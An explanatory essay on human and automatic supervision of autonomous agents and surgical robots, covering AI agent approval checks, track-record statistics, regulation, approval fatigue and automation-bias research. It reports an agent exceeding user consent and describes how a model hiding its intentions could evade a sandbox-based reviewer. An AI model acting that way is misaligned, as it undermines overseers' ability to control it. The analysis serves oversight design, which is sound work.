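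In Anthropic's tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by its staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up some work does not give permission to overwrite its history.

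A second model that reviews an agent's actions is an automatic check rather than a supervisor, because no person approves the actions. In OpenAI's example, the agent consulted the user three times in 10,000 actions, so it was almost fully autonomous within its limits. Whether that is safe depends mainly on how good the check and the sandbox are.

### How many requests a person can check

If an agent makes 200 requests an hour and the supervisor spends 15 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take 50 minutes of every hour. That leaves her no time to supervise a second agent, and 15 seconds is hardly enough to compare an invoice with an order.

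Requiring approval for only some actions greatly reduces the supervisor's workload. In OpenAI's example, only 7.2% of actions went outside the sandbox. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and the same share needs approval, the supervisor receives about 14 requests an hour. At 15 seconds each, she can review them in less than four minutes. If she still spends 50 minutes an hour reviewing, she can give each request about three and a half minutes.

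### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose the invoice agent has made *n* payments under supervision without a failure, and the company wants to know whether it can stop approving them. If the agent fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

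(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

The company therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If the agent fails once, the company needs about 475 trials to show that the rate is below 1%.

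The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of a failure. If payments average £5,000 and a failure loses the whole amount, a 1% failure rate costs an average of £50 per payment, which is probably much more than a few minutes of checking would cost. The same rate may be acceptable for accounting entries that take a minute to correct.

Each type of action also needs its own track record, because thousands of correctly read emails are no evidence that the agent pays the right people. At five payments per working day, it takes about three months to observe 300 trials and more than two years to observe 3,000. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

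A model update weakens the inference because the trials tested the old model. The new model may be better on average and still fail in cases the old one handled. The old record is some reason for confidence, but the 3/*n* bound no longer applies. The bound also doesn't apply to new kinds of task. Three hundred trials without a failure on domestic invoices do not bound the failure rate on invoices in foreign currencies, which may be much higher.

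Even without such changes, the calculation can mislead. Three hundred nearly identical invoices from one supplier may provide little more evidence than a single trial, and a fraudster will look for the cases where the agent fails. And if the company's auditors notice only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 2%.

### Autonomy certificates

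Feng and colleagues, who define five levels of autonomy, propose autonomy certificates that would show other people the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below the stated level of autonomy. An independent body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that the UK AI Security Institute, a government agency, or METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could do this. A developer who changed the model, tools or environment would have to renew the certificate, although minor changes could get a faster review.

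Certificates could help developers combine agents from different companies. A group of agents does nothing if they all wait for instructions, and people may find it hard to steer or audit if they all work alone. However, a certificate would not establish that an agent is safe or that its user reads requests before approving them.

A single maximum level also fits poorly with supervision that varies by action. The invoice agent is close to L5 when it reads and at L4 when it makes a large payment. A certificate could give a separate maximum for each type of action, but the testing would take longer, and the developer might have to repeat much of it after every update.

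### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include many that employers use in hiring and lenders use to assess credit. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which allows supervision to vary from one action to another.

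Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 14 does not generally require them to approve each output in advance. However, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

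None of this applies yet. The EU originally set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed it. For uses such as employment and credit assessment, the date is now 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. Even then, Article 14 will cover an ordinary coding agent only if someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

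Singapore's framework is closer to supervision by action, but it is guidance, not law. IMDA asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice the normal length. Users may add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the approver may have to write down a reason. A change of model or tools should trigger a new review.

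### When approval becomes a habit

Critics object that people stop reading requests once they have approved enough of them. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

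The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through, so combining the two would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. The experiment also measured only detection, not how often the testers or the automatic check would have stopped a harmless command.

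Selective approval partly answers this objection by reducing the number of requests. But fewer requests cannot be enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in the session. The requests themselves may need to change. CodeBuddy, for example, explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

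A company can also check its supervisors. IMDA suggests monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. The override rate alone is a poor guide to how well they supervise, but a company can measure their detection rate directly by planting a few harmless fake actions that look dangerous, as Anthropic did.

GitLab argues that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none, because it creates false confidence. If a supervisor misses most of the planted errors, the company should probably replace her approval with a fixed limit or bar the agent from taking the action. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

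### Harm from a chain of harmless actions

Setting supervision action by action can also miss harm that no single action causes. An agent might read a customer list, copy part of it into a report and upload the report to a public website. Reading the list is harmless, the copy is easy to delete, and the company publishes reports every week, but together the steps expose customers' private data. Similarly, if only payments above £200 need approval, an agent could spend £1,900 without approval by making ten payments of £190.

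The reviewing agent in Codex is vulnerable to a model that hides its intentions, because it considers only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could act unseen inside the sandbox or make a request that looks innocent.

Anthropic's check covers more of the chain of actions. It treats commands joined together as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the check includes what the program does. When the agent delegates work to a sub-agent, Anthropic checks the instruction at the start and the sub-agent's whole history at the end.

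Limits on totals help with repeated payments. IMDA describes a Hong Kong company, Terminal 3, that has an agent run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets the total the agent may transfer and the employee records it may use, and the hardware blocks anything beyond those limits. To guard against data leaks, IMDA recommends mapping how untrusted information could move through the system. A company could map its private data in a similar way and require approval for any outgoing message once the agent has opened a customer's file.

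A chain can also start with a mistake. In IMDA's example, an agent makes up an inventory figure, which leads to orders in later steps that are far too large or too small. Each order looks reasonable to a supervisor who sees only the order and the figure. To catch the error, she would need to know where the figure came from or compare it with a separate count.

All of these rules depend on someone having thought of the dangerous combination in advance. When there are too many possible combinations to list, a person has to judge the whole job by reading the plan before the agent starts and checking the result before anyone relies on it. She may still have to rule out irreversible actions while the agent works, because the money may already be gone when she sees the result.

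## Evidence from medical robots

Surgeons closely supervise dental and orthopaedic robots, including those described as autonomous, because bone can't be put back once it is drilled away. Studies of these robots in patients therefore compare different degrees of supervised autonomy, or compare a supervised robot with a surgeon working without one. They don't show how the same robot would perform unsupervised.

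Most of the studies also measure accuracy, meaning how close the implant or cut came to the plan. Patients care about pain, injury, how well the tooth or joint works and how long it lasts. Better accuracy may improve these outcomes, but only if the plan was good and the errors avoided were large enough to affect them.

### Three dental robots on model jaws

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of dental implant placement using different dynamic navigation and robotic systems*, compared an active, a semi-active and a passive robot under the same conditions. They printed identical resin jaws, each missing a front tooth and a molar, and fixed them in a dummy head. One surgeon with more than five years' experience used each robot to place 24 implants in 12 jaws.

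The active and semi-active robots drilled by themselves, though the surgeon had to pull the semi-active robot's arm into place. With the passive robot, the surgeon also moved the drill through the bone, while the arm kept it on the planned line.

The study also included two navigation systems, which show the drill's position on a screen while the surgeon holds it freely. They differ in how a camera tracks the instruments. Three surgeons placed 72 implants with each system. A surgeon who had not taken part in the operations then compared scans of the finished jaws with the plans.

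| System | Who moves the drill through the bone | Average deviation at the top of the implant | At the tip | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, instruments emit light | Surgeon, guided by a screen | 0.85 mm | 1.11 mm | 1.78° |
| Navigation, instruments reflect light | Surgeon, guided by a screen | 1.05 mm | 1.07 mm | 1.99° |
| Passive robot | Surgeon, held on course by the arm | 0.40 mm | 0.50 mm | 1.04° |
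| Semi-active robot | Robot | 0.33 mm | 0.36 mm | 0.42° |
| Active robot | Robot | 0.29 mm | 0.29 mm | 0.61° |

The active robot came closest to the plan at both ends of the implant, but its advantage over the semi-active robot was small enough to be due to chance. The only statistically significant difference between the two was in the angle, where the semi-active robot did better. Xu and colleagues' table puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.034, while their text puts it below 0.001. The table is probably right, because a simple test on the published averages and spreads gives about 0.004, which rises to about 0.04 after correcting for the ten possible pairs among five systems.

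A patient would be unlikely to notice the difference. Tilting an 11.5 mm implant by another 0.19° moves its tip by about 0.04 mm.

There was also little reason to expect the active robot to do better than the semi-active one, because they differ mainly in who brings the arm into the mouth. The semi-active robot's better angle could easily have a cause other than autonomy, because each robot came from a different company. The semi-active robot recognised the reference markers on the jaw automatically, while the surgeon had to select them by hand for the other two. The researchers also measured the active and semi-active robots' results with each maker's own software.

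The passive robot had larger tip and angle errors than the active one, and a larger angle error than the semi-active one. This fits the idea that a surgeon's hand adds some error even when a robotic arm restrains it. But the passive robot was also a different product, so the study cannot separate the effect of the hand from that of the machine.

The largest improvement came from adding a robotic arm while the surgeon still moved the drill. The passive robot reduced the average deviation at the tip by about 0.6 mm compared with the navigation systems, and the active robot reduced it by another 0.2 mm. The comparison between navigation and the passive robot is also better controlled than the one between the two robots, because one company made the passive robot and the navigation systems, and the researchers measured the results with the same software. Its main weakness is that three surgeons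 used the navigation systems and only one used the passive robot.

The worst results may matter more than the averages, since a single deep or crooked hole can injure a nerve. The largest deviation at the tip was 0.56 mm for the active robot, 0.71 mm for the semi-active robot, 0.95 mm for the passive robot and 2.08 mm for one of the navigation systems. Surgeons commonly leave a 2 mm safety margin around important structures. All three robots were well within that margin, but 24 implants are too few to show how bad a rare failure could be.

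A resin jaw doesn't bleed, produce saliva or move, and it is equally hard throughout, so a supervisor would have less to do than with a real patient. Xu and colleagues point out that a surgeon holding the drill can feel how dense the bone is and change the sequence of drills to suit it, whereas the robots they tested could not display bone density. In a test on uniform resin, the surgeon can't benefit from that information.

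### Dental robots in patients

*Accuracy of robotic computer-assisted implant surgery in clinical studies* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 studies of patients with a total of 908 implants. The average deviation was 0.69 mm at the top of the implant, 0.72 mm at the tip and 1.62° in angle. These errors are larger than those of the robots tested on resin jaws, as one would expect in real mouths.

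Ten of the studies used robots that the review calls autonomous and six used robots it calls semi-active.

| | Autonomous robots | Semi-active robots |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation at the top | 0.62 mm | 0.81 mm |
| Deviation at the tip | 0.66 mm | 0.83 mm |
| Angle | 1.53° | 1.81° |

The autonomous robots had a lower average error on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This does not show that the two kinds of robot are equally accurate. Judging by the published margins of error, the autonomous robots' advantage at the top of the implant could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4 mm.

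Luo and colleagues use different categories from those in the resin study. They call a robot semi-active if it guides the drill while the surgeon controls the drilling, which is close to what Xu and colleagues call passive. They call a robot autonomous if it does the drilling itself, and this group includes the Remebot, which Xu and colleagues tested as their semi-active robot. Directly comparing the two papers' "semi-active" results would therefore mean comparing different ways of working.

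One product accounts for much of the gap. Two of the six semi-active studies used the Yomi, which tracks the patient through a mechanical linkage instead of a camera, and they supplied 311 of the 450 semi-active implants. The Yomi's average deviation at the top was 1.09 mm, significantly larger than that of the robots with cameras. A simple average over all the implants, which is cruder than the review's method, gives about 0.97 mm for the semi-active robots and 0.61 mm for the autonomous ones. Without the Yomi, the semi-active figure falls to 0.70 mm. The tracking method may therefore explain more of the difference than the surgeon's involvement does, though the Yomi also differs from the other robots in ways besides tracking.

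Luo and colleagues conclude that the robots are accurate enough to keep a safe distance from the nerve in the lower jaw, because even the upper end of the margin of error around the average deviation is well below 2 mm. This is reassuring about the typical implant, but the margin only measures uncertainty about the average, and individual implants can deviate by more. In the larger of the two Yomi studies, the deviation at the tip averaged 1.12 mm with a standard deviation of 0.69 mm, so some of its 273 implants could well have been more than 2 mm off. Whether that injured anyone would depend on the direction of the error and how much room the plan left.

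There is much less evidence about patients' outcomes. Most of the 16 studies reported no complications, and the rest gave no information about them. Only two were randomised trials, and both compared a robot with a surgeon working freehand. All 16 studies covered only the period soon after surgery, so they cannot show whether a more accurately placed implant lasts longer.

The most favourable recent claim for autonomy comes from Xing Gao, Tresguerres and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Accuracy and Patient Experience Following Robotic-Assisted Full-Arch Implant Rehabilitation*. They used the Yakebot, an active robot, to place 36 implants in six patients who had lost all the teeth in one or both jaws. This is harder than replacing one tooth, because no neighbouring teeth can serve as fixed reference points. On average, the implants were 0.45 mm from the planned position at the top and 0.47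 mm at the tip, and their angle was off by 1.30°. The deviation was hardly larger at the tip than at the top, which suggests that the drill did not drift as it went deeper.

Xing Gao and colleagues compare these figures with published results for semi-autonomous robots, including one trial with deviations of 0.93 mm, 1.07 mm and 3.10°. They suggest that a more autonomous procedure may reduce errors in transferring the plan to the patient. However, they had no control group, and their good results could have come from precautions that a team with a less autonomous robot could also take. They screwed three reference pins into each patient's jawbone, scanned the patient again with the pins in place, and flattened the bone surface so that the drill would not slip.

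Other comparisons across studies support the opposite conclusion. Luo and colleagues' review includes a semi-active robot, the Langyue, that placed nine implants in two patients with no teeth. The implants deviated by 0.53 mm at the top and 0.58 mm at the tip, slightly more than the Yakebot's, but their angle was off by only 0.77°, less than the Yakebot's. In another team's autonomous full-arch operations, 102 implants had the same deviations at the top and tip, but their angle was off by 1.83°. Either kind of robot could look better depending on which studies are compared.

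The six patients were very satisfied, and all said they would choose the robot again. They rated their pain a week after surgery at 2.2 out of 10 on average. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of these results was due to the robot, the small incisions or the care they received.

Xing Gao and colleagues call their robot "task-autonomous rather than fully autonomous", and they describe the surgeon's role in more detail than most such papers do. The surgeon gave the anaesthetic, placed the pins, checked the calibration and then supervised the drilling by watching and by listening to the drill, whose sound changes as it moves through bone.

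The surgeon never had to switch to conventional surgery during the 36 implants. This helps in judging whether the supervisor was necessary, but the sample is too small to settle the question. If each implant counts as an independent trial, the true rate of such takeovers could still be as high as 8%. Implants in the same mouth share the same pins and calibration, so it may be fairer to count patients. With no takeovers in six patients, the rate could be as high as 39%. The paper also doesn't record how often the surgeon paused the robot or made a smaller correction.

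### Injuries and abandoned operations in knee surgery

Knee surgeons use robots to cut the ends of the thighbone and shinbone to fit an artificial joint. *Survivorship in robotic total knee arthroplasty compared with conventional total knee arthroplasty* classifies robots as active if they make the cuts and semi-active if they guide the surgeon's cuts. The surgeon's role differs much more between these two types than it does in dentistry, so knee surgery is more likely to show whether it matters who does the cutting.

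Nogalo, Meena and colleagues (2022), in *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*, reviewed 21 studies published up to the end of 2021. They found that injuries to bone and soft tissue were more common with active robots, and that the only robots surgeons had abandoned, before or during the operation, were active ones.

Park and Lee reported five injuries among 32 patients operated on with ROBODOC, an active robot: a torn kneecap tendon, a dislocated kneecap, a broken kneecap, a fracture of the thighbone just above the knee, and a nerve injury. Song and colleagues reported two scraped tendons among 50 ROBODOC patients. Held and colleagues reported one torn tendon among 111 patients whose surgeons used the NAVIO, a semi-active robot. Together, the three studies reported seven injuries among 82 patients with an active robot (8.5%) and one among 111 with a semi-active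 robot (0.9%).

The risk is known less precisely than these percentages suggest. The review also lists the thighbone fracture among those caused by the pins that attach tracking equipment to the bone. If a pin caused it rather than the robot's cutting, the count for active robots falls to six. Several injuries may also have happened to the same patient.

A bigger problem is that the calculation includes only studies that reported an injury. The review's largest trial of an active robot had 975 patients in the robot group, but the injury table includes none of them. If the other studies had no injuries, the rates drop to about 0.5% for active robots and 0.03% for semi-active ones. Active robots still look worse, but the assumption is doubtful because a study of operating times might not mention a scraped tendon.

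Surgeons can also injure these tissues without a robot. In Held and colleagues' study, one of the 110 patients who had conventional surgery suffered a torn kneecap tendon, as did one patient in the robot group. Nogalo and colleagues mention a study by Kayani and colleagues in which operations with a robotic arm damaged less bone and soft tissue than conventional ones.

Nogalo and colleagues attribute the extra injuries to the active robot's independence from the surgeon. This is plausible because an active robot follows a plan of the bone, while a surgeon who guides the saw can see a tendon in its way and stop before touching it. Semi-active robots add a safeguard by automatically resisting any movement outside the planned area.

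The age of the machines is another possible cause. According to *Robotic arm-assisted arthroplasty*, the first knee robots were active, could not correct themselves and were awkward to use, and engineers developed semi-active robots in response. The studies of injuries with ROBODOC date from 2007 and 2012, and the NAVIO study from 2021. Cameras, software and surgical technique could all have improved between those dates. The review's one study of a newer active robot, the TSolution One, followed 115 patients. It reported a metal tack left in one patient's thighbone and three stiff knees, but none of the injuries seen with ROBODOC.

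A surgeon supervised all of these operations. If the robot's cutting caused any of the injuries, supervision failed to prevent those. Nobody counted how many other injuries the surgeons prevented.

The abandoned operations are better evidence of what would happen without a surgeon. In the largest series, by Chun and colleagues, surgeons gave up using ROBODOC in 22 of 100 planned joint replacements (22%). They stopped twice during planning, five times after the anaesthetic, five times after opening the knee, and ten times after the robot had started cutting. One of the 22 abandoned operations was not on a knee. Nogalo and colleagues give the size of this series as 62 in one table, which would make the rate 35%, but the percentages in another table imply 100, which is correct for the series as a whole.

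Surgeons also abandoned the robot in three of 31 operations (9.7%, although the review reports 12.5%) in a trial by Liow and colleagues, and in one of 70 in a study by Siebert and colleagues. Altogether, surgeons had to finish 26 of 201 operations, or about 13%, by other means. Without a surgeon to take over, the ten patients in Chun's series whose operations stopped after cutting began would have been left with a partly cut joint.

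This is good evidence that these robots needed a fallback, but weaker evidence that they needed someone to watch for mistakes. Liow and colleagues' three cases involved one motor fault and two technical faults around the shinbone, and Siebert and colleagues' case involved a defective marker. A machine can often detect faults like these and stop, and a surgeon in the next room might then be able to take over. The detection rate matters most when the robot keeps cutting in the wrong place without signalling a fault, and the review has no figures for such cases.

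The absence of abandoned operations with semi-active robots may be partly due to underreporting. A surgeon who is already holding the saw can stop using the robot's guidance without much disruption, and might not record it as a failure. Nogalo and colleagues themselves cite abandonment rates of 1% to 12% for robotic joint replacement across all kinds of robot.

Some of the harm does not depend on whether the surgeon or the robot does the cutting. Both kinds of robot usually need pins in the thighbone and shinbone to track the leg, and the holes weaken the bone. In a study of 1,702 operations with the semi-active Mako, three patients later broke the thighbone at a pin hole. Giving the surgeon more control over the saw would not have prevented those fractures, though smaller pins or different pin positions might have.

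Little research has compared how long artificial joints last after surgery by active robots and after surgery with semi-active ones. A convincing test would use the same robot for all patients, randomly assign whether it cuts by itself or restrains the surgeon's saw, and count injuries the same way in both groups.

### More precise cuts, but similar knees

There is better evidence from knee surgery than from dentistry on whether accuracy helps patients. Most of the knee surgery evidence concerns semi-active robots that assist surgeons, so it is only indirectly relevant to supervised autonomy. But many claims for autonomous robots assume that a more accurate operation is a better one, and this evidence tests that assumption.

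RACER-Knee, a trial that Helen Parsons and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in August 2026, randomly assigned 168 patients to surgery with the Mako and 171 to surgery with conventional instruments. Thirty-three surgeons at ten British hospitals took part, and neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew which operation each patient had received. The main measure was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning that patients notice the joint less in daily life.

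HealthDay's *Robotic Arm-Assisted TKR Offers Similar Outcome to Conventional TKR* (2026) reports that the average score after a year was 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. The adjusted difference was 1.5 points in favour of conventional surgery, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points in its favour to 4.5 points in favour of the robot. A large benefit from the robot is therefore unlikely, at least in the first year. Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event.

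Medical Dialogues' *RACER-Knee Trial* reports that using a robot made knee replacements more precise but didn't make patients feel any better. The robot's maker, Stryker, helped to fund the trial, so the result is harder to dismiss as the work of sceptics. Surgeons already use robots in 6% of knee replacements in Britain, 16% in the United States and 42% in Australia, according to the University of Warwick, which helped to run the trial.

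Earlier evidence on active robots is similar. *Robotic-assisted total knee replacement* (Baklola, Al-Bawah and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of seven randomised trials with 1,942 patients, covering both ROBODOC and the semi-active NAVIO. The robots aligned the leg more accurately, but movement, complications and patients' own ratings did not differ significantly. Results seem much the same whether the robot does the cutting or restrains the surgeon, although this analysis was not designed to compare the two.

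Baklola and colleagues offer several explanations. Surgeons may be aiming at the wrong target, since a perfectly straight leg may not suit every patient. The tension in the ligaments may matter more than aligning the bone another fraction of a degree more accurately. Patients' expectations, mood and sensitivity to pain also affect how they rate a new knee. If the target is wrong, a robot that hits it more reliably will not help, and a supervisor who checks only whether the robot follows the plan will not notice the problem.

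Some evidence favours the robots. *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty* (2025), a randomised trial of a handheld robot, found significantly better patient-reported scores with the robot and no difference in serious adverse events. Surgeons needed to release a ligament in 7% of the robotic operations and 50% of the conventional ones, which could be one reason for the better scores. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* (2025), a combined analysis of earlier studies, also favours robotic surgery. It came out before RACER-Knee, whose masking should have prevented patients from rating their knees more highly just because they knew a robot had been used.

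Robots also have drawbacks that measures of accuracy leave out. In the trial with 975 robotic patients, operations with ROBODOC took 97 minutes on average, compared with 69 for conventional surgery. The semi-active robots in Nogalo and colleagues' review added about 4 to 30 minutes. Infections tend to be more common after longer operations, and two other reviews cited by Nogalo and colleagues found deep infection rates of 1.6% to 1.7% with robots and 0.44% to 1.0% without. The difference may shrink as teams gain experience, since surgeons generally became faster after their first 7 to 43 robotic operations.

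### Soft tissue and the bowel

Soft tissue is a harder test of autonomy than bone. Bone keeps its shape while a robot cuts it, so a plan made from a scan remains valid throughout the operation. Intestines stretch, slip and move with the patient's breathing, so a robot operating on them has to keep revising its plan. The best-known soft-tissue experiments have used animals or artificial organs.

In *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) tested the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) on stitching two ends of a small intestine together through keyhole incisions. The robot proposed stitching plans, an operator chose one, and the robot then did most of the sewing by itself. On artificial tissue, its stitches were more consistent and accurate than those of expert surgeons using either ordinary keyhole instruments or a robot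 they controlled. The team then operated on four live pigs and followed them for a week.

STAR shows that a supervised robot can sew more evenly than a surgeon. Evenly spaced stitches are desirable because a gap between them can leak. But four pigs are far too few to measure how often leaks occur, and every result depended partly on the operator's choice of plan.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a robot on its own. They trained their system, SRT-H, on recordings of surgeons to clip and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. One AI model generates the next instruction in ordinary language, such as a correction after a poor grip, and another turns it into movements. The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of the eight pig gallbladders in the test, and nobody intervened.

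It was acceptable to let the robot operate alone because the gallbladders were no longer inside an animal, so they could not bleed and a mistake could not hurt anyone. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the same calculation that applies to an invoice agent with no recorded failures. The experiment had no supervised group, so it cannot show whether a surgeon's supervision would have improved or worsened the results.

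The cleanest comparison between degrees of autonomy comes from endoscopy. In *Enabling the future of colonoscopy with intelligent and autonomous magnetic manipulation*, Martin, Scaglioni and colleagues (2020) tested a capsule on a thin cable, which a robotic arm pulls through the bowel with a magnet outside the body. Ten people with no expertise in colonoscopy tried to steer it through an artificial colon within 20 minutes, using the same robot in three modes:

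- In direct control, the user moved the robotic arm with a joystick and had to work out how the magnet would affect the capsule. 58% of attempts succeeded.
- In assisted control, the user indicated where the capsule should go and the computer worked out how to move the magnet. 96% succeeded.
- In semi-autonomous control, the computer found the way through the colon from the camera image, while the user watched and could override it. All the attempts succeeded.

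The machine and the users stayed the same, so the differences are much easier to attribute to the control mode than they are in the comparison of three companies' dental robots. Nearly all the improvement came from having the computer control the magnet while the user still chose the direction. Letting the computer choose the direction as well added four percentage points, too small a gain to be sure of with ten participants.

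The users' inexperience probably made the computer's help look more valuable than it would be to a specialist. Reaching the end of an artificial colon also tests only part of a colonoscopy, which is done to find and remove growths that could become cancer. Users who no longer have to steer might have more attention left for that work, or might pay less attention to everything, and it is impossible to tell which from the success rates.

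## Evidence on whether people catch a reliable machine's errors

The colonoscopy experiment didn't settle whether people watch more closely or stop watching when they no longer have to steer. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly in control rooms, cockpits and computer-aided decision-making. Their work matters here because the surgical studies didn't measure the detection rate.

### What watching does to the watcher

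Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that when a computer controls an industrial plant, the operators still have to watch the computer and take over when it fails, and that automation makes both jobs harder.

An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the computer may control the plant like a novice. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone responding to an alarm can't do.

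Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

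Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because companies install it to decide better or faster than a person. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She calls this "an impossible task". The problem is smaller when the supervisor has separate evidence of a failure, as the Bern surgeon did from the nerve electrodes.

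Bainbridge argues from earlier research and industrial experience, and gives no detection rates. She recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and an automatic response where a failure unfolds within seconds. She wants operators to keep practising for slower failures, and does not conclude that companies should remove the operator.

People sometimes distrust machines, too. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there.

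Later researchers distinguish two kinds of error from automation bias. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, they follow the machine's wrong advice. A surgeon watching a robot drill is mainly at risk of omission, while someone approving a proposed diagnosis is mainly at risk of commission.

### More automation and worse failures

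In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that giving a machine more of a task improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments.

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system ranked higher if it performed more of a given function, or if it took on a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when a measure rises with the degree of automation.

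| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine operation is the clearest result. The findings on workload and awareness are weaker, because results differed between experiments. Awareness improved with more automation in two of the 11 experiments that measured it.

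The trade-off looked steepest in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these experiments. The researchers suggest that people stay aware of what is happening when they choose the action themselves. But the correlation is much less secure than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, based on the researchers' list of individual results.

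The meta-analysis has other limits. It considered whether each difference was statistically significant but not how large it was, and most of the experiments were done on students. It also ranked systems by how much they did rather than how rarely they failed, and a machine that does very little can be extremely reliable.

It is also better evidence about how well people take over a task than about whether they notice errors. In the nine experiments with a breakdown, the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the task by hand. A surgeon who sees a dental robot heading the wrong way only has to press a pedal, which takes attention but little manual skill, though she does need that skill if she then has to finish drilling herself.

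In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among professionals. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, with different degrees of automation. Their awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers also did not see the expected effects on workload or on how the crews handled failures.

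Wickens and colleagues reply that the fault was in a valve in the plant, while the support system kept working and could have helped the crews deal with the fault. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The test of awareness asked which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings of the systems fitted the trade-off.

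The point about the valve seems decisive, because an experiment in which the automation never fails can't show how people cope when it does. But the reply doesn't supply the missing evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that experiments on simple tasks are a poor basis for predictions about complex systems, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. If so, we may not learn much about surgery from a nuclear simulator either.

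### When a person has the final say over an AI

Experiments on AI advice come closer to comparing supervised systems with fully autonomous ones, because some also measure the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the experiments gave 370 comparisons in total.

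The combinations of people and machines did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of person or AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
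| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

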